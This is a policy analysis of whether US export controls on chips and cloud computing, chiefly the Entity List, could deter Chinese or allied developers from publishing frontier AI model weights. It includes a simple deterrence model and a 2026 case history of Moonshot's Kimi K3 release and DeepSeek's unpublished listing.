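# Cutting off chips and cloud computing to deter the release of frontier AI weights

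## How the United States cuts an AI developer off from chips

The weights of an AI model are the numbers adjusted during training, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for new purposes and remove the developer's safeguards. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others make an open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, because copies soon spread around the world.

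A government that thinks a frontier model (one near the limit of what AI can currently do) is too dangerous to publish has to change the developer's mind before release. The US government has few ways to do this with a Chinese developer, since its courts and regulators have no direct power over the company. But it does have control over the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from US designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Compute denial means using that control to penalize a developer that publishes the weights, by cutting off its access to future chips and rented computing. The severity of the penalty depends on what the law covers and how much American hardware the developer could otherwise have bought.

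### What developers use compute for

Compute means the chips, and the time on them, that a developer uses to train and run models. The final training run usually uses the largest single block of compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion active weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H200, the main chip in the licensing history below, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real run. Ten thousand H200s would complete the training run in about 26 days.

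Before the final training run, developers train many smaller models to compare designs and data, and these experiments can use more compute in total than the final run. After training, serving users takes about two operations per active weight per token. At that rate, the example model would have used as much compute answering people as it did in training once it had handled 45 trillion tokens.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can serve the model on their own chips, so cutting off the developer's compute can't take the model out of circulation. The developer still stands to lose the means to build its next model and some of the income from serving the current one itself.

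### The Entity List, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An annex to those rules, the Entity List, names organizations to which nobody may send controlled US goods, software or technology without a licence. BIS cannot use the list against an American developer, because the underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes a list of foreign persons, and a sale from one US company to another inside the country is not an export.

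The legal standard for listing an organization is loose. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The organization need not have broken any law. Because a significant risk is enough, the government could in principle list a developer even before a release. The notice doesn't establish that publishing weights counts as such an activity. It put the Chinese developer Zhipu on the list over military modernization and doesn't mention publication.

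The End-User Review Committee decides which organizations go on the list and which come off. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding an organization takes a majority vote, which means three departments, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Because any one department can block a removal, it is hard for anyone to promise a developer that good behaviour will get it off the list.

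The government can also act quickly. The statute lets BIS skip advance notice and public comment, and the January 2025 listings took effect on the day they were published, with a grace period of about a month for goods already in transit.

Once a firm is listed, anyone who wants to send it an item "subject to the EAR" needs a licence, whether the item leaves the United States, moves between two foreign countries or is transferred within China. Most of the usual licence exceptions no longer apply. BIS reviews applications for most listed firms under a presumption of denial, though exporters can always apply, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). These requirements are in addition to any other controls on the item, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025).

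A listing requires a licence to send controlled items to a company. It does not ban the company's products, though people often assume it does. The listing does not by itself stop a programmer in Ohio from downloading a listed developer's weights, or a cloud company from hosting them for its own customers, provided that the cloud company sends no controlled items back to the developer. Congress or an agency could restrict use of the models under other laws, but that would take a separate decision. The listed developer can still read published papers and download open-source software and other people's open weights.

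A listing is weakest against rented computing. For years Commerce took the position that using cloud software over a network, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces this position to BIS advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and notes that a bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access. Under that position, a listed developer could rent time on chips in, say, Malaysia, because no chip moves to the developer. A BIS rule of November 2026 on data centres targets such rental through the chips that the data centre buys, and it applies to Chinese customers whether or not they are on the Entity List.

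### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its best chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a rule confined to goods leaving American ports would miss a good deal. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. For advanced computing chips it works as a test with three parts:

1. The product is an advanced chip, or a computer containing one, that meets the technical description in the BIS control list.
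2. Its maker produced it from certain US-controlled software or technology, or in a plant or with equipment that the rule covers.
3. It is going to a destination within the rule's scope.

A chip that meets all three parts is subject to the EAR, and the seller needs a licence just as if the chip were being exported from the United States. Most advanced chips meet the second part, because advanced chip factories almost everywhere depend on American tools and design software. The third part was narrower until January 2025, when BIS extended it to every destination in the world, according to a client note that month from the law firm Covington. The November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope but scrapped most of the regulation that had introduced it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

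An ordinary listing doesn't make more goods subject to the EAR. BIS can do that for a particular firm by adding a footnote to its entry, which brings in more foreign-made items under a separate version of the rule. Zhipu's entries have no such footnote. For a developer with an ordinary listing, the general chip rule is what stops a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip, and that rule already covers every buyer in China.

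### Subsidiaries

BIS lists companies by name, and it needed ten separate entries to cover Zhipu and its related companies. Until 2025, restrictions on a parent company did not extend to legally distinct subsidiaries that BIS had not listed, however close their ties.

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued a rule to change this, under which any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed firms would automatically face the same restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that stakes are added together, so holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed firms reach the threshold, and that indirect ownership through intermediate companies also counts. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a company that a listed firm runs through board seats but owns only 40% of stays outside it, although a significant minority stake obliges the exporter to check the company more carefully.

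The Affiliates Rule is not in force. A notice from BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and on 5 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that Washington agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports, and that the new date matches the end of the extended trade truce. The rule has not been repealed and takes effect in January unless BIS acts again.

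For now, a listed developer can own a subsidiary that faces no Entity List restrictions of its own. The subsidiary can buy ordinary servers, network equipment and software as freely as any other unlisted Chinese company. But it still comes under the chip controls that cover all of China, it may not pass controlled goods to its parent without a licence, and BIS can add it to the list by name.

### What an unlisted Chinese developer can still buy

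Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, and BIS tightened these controls in October 2023 and December 2024. Listing a Chinese developer cuts it off only from what the controls still allow it to buy, so the size of the penalty depends on how much that is.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to stay under the 2023 limits, has a TPP of about 2,400, though its fast memory makes it better at running models for users than that gap suggests. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 too, and that summer it agreed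 to grant them.

The larger easing came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for sales of H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. The new policy covers the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips that were on sale in the United States at the time. It isn't clear that the H20, which was made for China, meets that last condition. The ceiling is a TPP of 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

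The easier review comes with heavy conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to US customers for domestic use, a US laboratory must test the chips first, and H200s that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff. The easier review also applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, or to transfer them within China, still face a presumption of denial.

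BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested under this policy from December 2025 through May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent and Baidu got everything they asked for, while Alibaba had sought roughly 950,000. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, so that list doesn't block chips the way the Entity List does.

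The figures for actual deliveries are hard to reconcile. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to the Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than twice as much as in the quarter before. That figure covers Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes both the H200 and the H20, and the company did not break it down by chip. If all of it came from H200s at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, it would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

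Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters for a much larger figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where Beijing restricts imports to push companies towards domestic chips. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $15 billion or more, several times what Nvidia has booked. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the 600,000 includes more than chips that customers had paid for. According to the same Reuters reporting, several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, which fits the revenue better. I think tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached Chinese developers by the autumn, a small fraction of what BIS approved.

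According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping US-licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. AMD also holds approvals for its comparable MI325X and has not said how many it has shipped.

In late November 2026, then, the difference that a listing makes looks like this:

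| What the developer wants | Unlisted Chinese developer | Listed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin chips | Barred | Barred |
| H200-class chips | Case-by-case licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | Presumption of denial |
| Ordinary US servers, network equipment and software | Mostly no licence needed | Licence needed, usually with a presumption of denial |
| Large-scale rental overseas | Subject to the November 2026 data-centre rule | Subject to the same rule |
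| Published software, papers and weights | Free to use | Free to use |

The second row accounts for most of the chip penalty, but a listed developer would currently lose very little under it. The penalty matters mainly for the future, because Nvidia might resume shipments or Washington might license better chips, and a listed developer would get neither. Tighter chip controls on all of China leave the United States with less to take away from any one developer there.

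### Why the penalty is indirect

Export law offers almost no way to take the simpler step of forbidding the release itself, because published information falls largely outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Weights that a developer has put online for anyone to download and share without restriction have broadly the same status as a published paper.

BIS has written one general control on model weights, which did not change this principle. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the entry covered only "non-public model weights", in Covington's summary. BIS reasoned at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including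 4E091. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the US developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of two closed models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown considers the letter unprecedented.

Even with a new control on published weights, a US agency would have no practical way to stop a developer that trains a model in China from uploading the weights from there. It could only penalise the developer afterwards, by cutting off goods it wants from American suppliers. To do that with the Entity List, the committee would have to find that publishing the weights was itself contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The standard is broad enough for such a finding, but the finding would be in tension with the only general rule BIS has ever written on weights, which let anyone publish them without a licence.

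## The argument that losing future computing would deter release

The argument for compute denial is that a developer will not release its weights if it expects to lose future computing as a penalty and values that computing more than the release. Most of the ideas behind this argument come from compute governance, a field of policy research on regulating AI through the hardware it runs on. Researchers in that field mostly wanted to prevent dangerous training runs, so their work only partly supports the argument.

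### Why a government can withdraw chips but not weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to control than data or algorithms. It is detectable in large amounts, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. It is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Regulators can quantify it by counting chips and adding up their rated speeds. And very few companies supply it. In 2020 TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips manufactured for outside customers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the finest circuits.

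Published weights are much harder to control than hardware because anyone can easily copy a file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares them to encryption, which the US government tried and failed to contain in the 1970s, rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It concludes that governments should move their controls to the hardware.

Sastry and colleagues mainly develop enforcement measures that would stop a prohibited training run before it happens, such as limiting how many chips can work together. They also briefly suggest that regulators could reduce a developer's compute "as a penalty for past violations", by which they mean breaches of rules on how developers use compute. Applying that penalty to the publication of weights would extend their proposal.

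Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. The paper rates closing a customer's account as "highly feasible", since cloud companies already do it routinely. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because cloud companies normally can't see their customers' code or data. They could cut off a developer whose name was on a list but might miss a shell company renting chips for that developer, since customers can fake much of the information that identifies them.

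Later work includes compute denial as one part of larger schemes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes cloud companies refusing service either before a violation or in response to one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states back limits on AI training with sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found export controls on AI chips in only three and limits on cloud access for non-members in only one.

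Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why these schemes aim mainly at training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. After a release, a government would have to police far smaller groups of chips than before.

### A model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and is deciding whether to publish the weights. Publishing would bring it a benefit, B. If BIS put the developer on the Entity List, it would lose access to compute worth V. It could make up a share of that compute, r, from stockpiles, smuggling, overseas rental or Chinese chips, so its net loss would be V × (1 − r). The developer puts the chance of a listing at p1 if it publishes and p0 if it doesn't.

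Publishing is then worth B − p1 × V × (1 − r), and holding back is worth −p0 × V × (1 − r). The developer does better by holding back only if

(p1 − p0) × V × (1 − r) > B

The left side is the expected loss that the release itself causes. The numbers below are invented, with B set at 100 throughout.

| p1 − p0 | V | r | Expected loss | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.6 | 80 | Releases |
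| 1 | 200 | 0.25 | 150 | Holds back |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.25 | 105 | Holds back, narrowly |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.25 | 7.5 | Releases |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 75 | Releases |

If the developer can replace 60% of what it loses, the threat doesn't deter release even when a listing is sure to follow. If it can replace 25%, the threat works if release raises the chance of a listing by at least 67 percentage points. An increase of only five percentage points is far too small. The increase could be that small because BIS would probably do nothing after a release, or because it would probably list the developer even without one.

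The probabilities in the model are the developer's own beliefs, which may differ from what officials intend. The model also assumes that the developer weighs gains and losses evenly. A company that feared ruin might withhold the weights at lower odds of losing computing, while a founder committed to open publication might release them even if the cutoff were certain.

V is hard to estimate. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60, according to estimates Barnett cites, so lost chips might seem to matter less over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues, however, that the same advances usually help to train larger models too, so developers with more chips stay ahead. If two developers start with the same number of chips, and one doubles its chips every year while the other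 gets no more, the first will have eight times as many after three years, and better algorithms available to both would not close that gap.

V is therefore high for a developer that wants to lead and lower for one that only wants to match last year's best models. Distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) lowers V further, because a follower can copy some of the capabilities that the leader used its compute to develop.

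### The penalty has to depend on the release

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only with an assurance not to shoot if they stop. In the model, that assurance keeps down p0, the probability that a developer loses its chips even if it withholds the weights. If a developer expects to lose its chips either way, the threat gives it no reason to withhold the weights.

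*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which states accept limits on weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and can lose that access if they break the rules. A similar bargain for AI might give a Chinese developer licences for H200-class chips as long as it submitted its models to testing and withheld the dangerous ones. Sastry and colleagues describe a version for cloud computing, in which a developer would have to hand over audit results before using compute for a large deployment.

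The Entity List is badly suited to this kind of bargain. BIS can list a Chinese developer for many reasons besides publication, as it did with Zhipu. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration has weighed sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation, an idea under discussion after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. A developer accused of distillation can't clear itself by keeping its weights private. Removal from the list takes a unanimous vote, so a listed developer can't count on getting off later, and it has little left to fear from the list.

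Developers also have to believe the threat. Listing a prominent Chinese company would cost Nvidia sales and might provoke Beijing to restrict rare earth exports again, and it would not recover weights that were already released. A developer could therefore reasonably doubt that the US government would follow through.

Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own country's AI would also be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. The United States doesn't fit that description well. Its export rules don't restrict published weights, and Axios reports that in July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, opposed restrictions on open-weight models in a joint letter. A threat would be more believable if Commerce had published a rule in advance specifying which models were too dangerous to release, who would test them, and what the penalty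 would be.

### Why a ban on all Chinese firms uses up the threat

To deter releases, a government has to leave Chinese developers with chips that it can later take away. This conflicts with denying chips to all of them, which it has reason to do if it wants to slow China down.

In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for three measures: ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on smuggling; acting against industrial-scale distillation; and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI, and he considers it "irrelevant" to that fear whether the government's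 models are public. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* describes his aim as slowing China down. He thinks the chip controls would also reduce the danger from open weights, but only indirectly, by hampering training in places that US law can't reach.

Under Amodei's policy, a Chinese developer would get no American chips whether or not it released its weights, so the threat of losing them would give it no reason to withhold the weights. He writes about deterring distillation, not the release of weights.

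Completely denying chips to a developer would make deterrence unnecessary, because a developer without enough chips couldn't train a frontier model. Few people expect the denial to be complete. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even some leading supporters of the controls tend to agree that China will still be able to develop frontier models. They defend the controls as a way to deny China the wider economic benefits of using AI at scale. A Chinese developer that trained a frontier model under a full ban could publish it without risking any legal supply of American chips.

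Partial bans have a milder version of the same effect. In the last row of the table, a developer's V has fallen from 200 to 100 because tighter country-wide controls have already taken away half of what it could lose from a listing. The threat of a listing no longer deters this developer, even if it is certain to be listed.

### What a Chinese developer gains by releasing

In ChinaTalk's interview *The Z.ai Playbook*, Zixuan Li, director of product at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), explained why the company publishes its weights. He said the top priority was contributing to research, then gave several commercial reasons in more detail.

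The main benefit of publishing weights is access to American customers. Many US companies won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers, but they will run a Chinese model on their own chips or through an American hosting company such as Fireworks or Groq. Publishing also brings fame, which Li thinks helps in China too, because Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans say about models and Chinese businesses pay attention to a developer's standing abroad. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but changed course after another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, released its R1 model. That release convinced Zhipu that it could become famous by publishing and still earn money from paid services.

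Publishing weights can also reduce a developer's sales. Customers ask Zhipu why they should pay for its service when they can run the same model themselves, and the company has responded with faster service and a coding subscription. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept one of the strongest, Qwen 3 Max, closed so that it could sell access. The benefit of publishing (B) is probably largest for a little-known developer that needs attention, and smaller for a company that already has a large cloud business.

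Li speaks for one company, and he had an obvious reason to put research first when talking to a mostly American audience. His commercial reasons are more specific and fit what the company did. He did not give a shortage of chips as a reason for publishing.

If Li is right about American customers, a ban on US companies using Chinese open weights would reduce B, giving developers less reason to publish future weights. They would still gain a reputation among researchers and customers in other countries. Amodei objects that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. That is true of weights that are already public, but the ban could prevent misuse of future weights if it deterred their release.

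### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the penalty comes after an act that nobody can undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible, and Barnett rates releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The reply is that most penalties cannot undo the act they punish. The threat works if it keeps the developer from publishing, and if it fails, punishing that developer may still deter others.

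This reply is reasonable when each release does limited harm. It is much weaker when a single release could cause a catastrophe, because the threat has to deter every developer. If ten developers each independently had a 10% chance of ignoring the threat, the chance that at least one would release its weights would be about 65%.

A government could still limit some of the harm after a release. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) relays the argument that most users will reach frontier open-weight models through cloud companies, which can check identities and keep logs. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. These would cost $1.6 million to $1.9 million at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, which most individuals could not afford but a state or a wealthy criminal group could.

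The threat also cannot deter a developer making its last release, because that developer has no future compute to lose. Few companies know that a release will be their last, but many know that it might be. Suppose the compute that a listing would deny is worth 50 to a developer in each future year, and there is an 80% chance each year that the developer will still be building frontier models the year after. The expected value of that compute is 50 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 200, the V used in most of the table. If the yearly chance of staying in business falls to 50%, V drops to 50, and no listing could outweigh a benefit of 100. The threat therefore works best on established companies with long plans, and poorly on failing start-ups and any developer that expects Washington to cut off all of China soon anyway.

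Compute denial may even make publishing more attractive. A developer that publishes loses income from customers who run the model elsewhere instead of paying for its service, but it loses much less if it has too few chips to serve them anyway. If fame and new business are worth 140 and the lost income is 40, B is 100. If a chip shortage would have limited that income to 10, B is 130. A commentary in Fortune (2026) claims that US chip controls had this kind of effect, pushing developers to write more efficient algorithms and to open up their models. The mechanism is plausible, but Li's account gives it little support, since his reasons were trust and fame.

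The objection applies to actual denial, because a threat that has not been carried out takes away no chips and so doesn't raise B in this way. Country-wide controls could make release more attractive to every Chinese developer, and a listing could do the same for the listed developer just when BIS has used its main penalty.

Denial could also increase r over time. The Decoder reports that critics of Amodei's position say cutting off American chips mainly helps China's chip industry grow. Defenders of the controls reply that China was working towards chip independence long before the United States imposed them in October 2022, an argument that Sastry and colleagues also record. Both can be true, since an industry that the government already supports will grow faster when it gains captive customers.

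### A developer in an allied country

Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, has more to lose than Chinese developers do. The country-wide controls on China don't apply to it, so it can buy the Blackwell and Rubin chips that Chinese developers can't, and it can rent from American cloud companies. It would also find lost computing harder to replace, because a company that depends on European customers and governments could hardly rely on smuggled chips.

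Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 600 and r is 0.1 for Mistral, so it would lose 540 if it were listed. With B at 100, the threat would work if a release raised the chance of a listing by about 19 percentage points. For the Chinese developer in the table, with a V of 200 and an r of 0.25, the increase would have to be 67 points. Washington could also assure Mistral more easily. It has few other reasons to list the company, so Mistral could be fairly confident that withholding the weights would keep it from being listed.

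The threat would be hard to believe. BIS has the legal power to list a French company, but it would be punishing an ally's best-known AI developer for something American companies are free to do. European governments could retaliate, and ASML's machines give them some leverage over the chip supply. They could also regulate Mistral themselves, which would be a more direct way to stop a dangerous release.

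Threatening allies would also have longer-term drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already worry that relying on foreign-owned data centres exposes them to political interference, and that several are paying for their own computing capacity. *Sovereign by necessity* treats open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones, and recommends keeping lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them. A US threat against Mistral would strengthen both concerns, so Mistral would find it easier to replace American compute and would have more customers for the weights it published.

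### Which states would have to take part

The United States would need help from several other governments to keep r low. Koopmanschap and Barten identify the companies that matter most. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines. The United States would also need help from Japan, whose companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the materials that chip factories use.

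US export rules already reach many products made in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but the US government depends on local governments to investigate companies and catch diverted shipments. Taiwan's cooperation matters most for withholding finished chips. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean cooperation also determines how quickly Chinese factories can make substitutes.

Countries that make no chips but host large data centres would also have to join, because a developer refused service in one country could otherwise rent computing power in another. For the same reason, Heim and colleagues say the success of their whole scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

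China makes its own AI chips, so cutting a Chinese developer off completely would require Beijing to withhold those chips too. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with Beijing may be possible on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because preventing them is also in China's interest. But if Beijing agreed that a model was too dangerous to publish, it could forbid the release directly, and Washington would not need to threaten the developer's chip supply.

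## The record of official threats, listings and delays

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to guess how much the release would raise its chance of being listed, and its best guide is what the US government has done so far. Most of the evidence concerns two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Senior officials publicly threatened Moonshot in July 2026, a few days before it published the weights of Kimi K3. A government committee approved a listing for DeepSeek in 2025, but the Commerce Department had still not published it in late November 2026.

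### Eleven days in July 2026

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot claimed that it came close to the best American models. Customers could use it on Moonshot's servers at once, but the company held back the weights. The model's download page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, showed a countdown to their planned release on 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

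Washington first blamed American companies. Nusca (2026) reports in *What will the White House do about China’s new AI models?* that David Sacks, the outgoing White House AI adviser, complained over the weekend that safety guardrails were making US models less competitive. On Monday 20 July, Axios reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models. Officials soon distanced themselves from that report.

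The first threat came on Tuesday 21 July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine the leading Chinese open-weight models for signs of stolen intellectual property. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". In the same interview, he said the administration supported open-source models.

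On Wednesday Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable to develop K3. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from China, and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports. Bessent said the same day that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

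The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". China's commerce ministry gave a longer reply, which CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) translates. The ministry said the Americans had no evidence and were applying a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. Moonshot did not respond publicly that week.

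A listing looked close by Friday 24 July. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List.

Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July, the day it had promised (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). It also released a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). By early November, it had published the weights of a newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

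BIS added no companies to the Entity List between the July threats and 23 November. That day it listed seven companies in Southeast Asia over suspected chip diversion. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names all seven. Moonshot was not among them, and it was still not on the list in late November, four months after the K3 release.

### A threat about distillation

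Both accusations were about how Moonshot built K3. If the company distilled Fable and trained on banned chips, it did so before 16 July, and keeping the weights private on 27 July would not have undone either. In the statements the press reported, no official asked Moonshot to withhold the weights or offered to drop the matter if it did.

In the deterrence model, this keeps p1 (the chance of a listing if the developer publishes) close to p0 (the chance if it doesn't). Suppose Moonshot believed after 22 July that it had a 40% chance of being listed if it withheld the weights and a 45% chance if it published them. In the earlier table, the expected loss from this five-point increase was far smaller than the benefit of releasing, so Moonshot would have had no reason to withhold the weights even if it took the threat entirely seriously.

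The release may have mattered indirectly, because officials had more reason to care about K3 if American businesses could download it. Chinese open-weight models were already winning US customers with low prices, and K3's debut set off a fall in technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Uren thinks the expected listings were meant to protect investment in American frontier models. A closed K3 would have been a weaker competitor and might have drawn less anger. So p1 − p0 was probably above zero, but nothing in the record suggests it was anywhere near the 67 percentage points required in the model's example.

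The threat might have been better at deterring distillation, but only if developers believed that avoiding distillation would keep them safe. The evidence against Moonshot is disputed. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Anthropic had earlier accused the company of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. But some experts doubted that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, because it had come out only shortly before K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said distillation could not explain away K3's performance. However, The Decoder reports that K3 lagged far behind the frontier in a British test of its hacking abilities and was weaker at mathematics, gaps that could point to distillation.

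A Chinese developer watching this argument might conclude that Washington will accuse any sufficiently good Chinese model of theft. It would then expect trouble regardless of whether it distilled another model or published its own weights.

The accusation about chips has a similar problem. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with it. If the accusation was true, Moonshot had already obtained chips that the country-wide controls were supposed to deny it, so it had less reason to fear that a listing would cut off its supply.

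### DeepSeek's unpublished listing

A month before K3 appeared, Reuters reported that the committee that decides on listings had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, together with the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The listings had not taken effect because Commerce had not published them. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites one source as saying that at least 75 of the companies awaiting a listing were Chinese firms working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

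A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for publishing its weights, had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced US chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The accusations did not concern its release of weights. The committee's own grounds are not public, because BIS has never published an entry for DeepSeek.

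The delay was part of a much wider pause in additions to the Entity List. Koren and Spicher (2026) counted additions for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names to the list every 35 days on average. It added none from October 2025 to 26 June 2026, when their count ended. At the earlier pace, BIS would have made about seven rounds of additions in those eight months.

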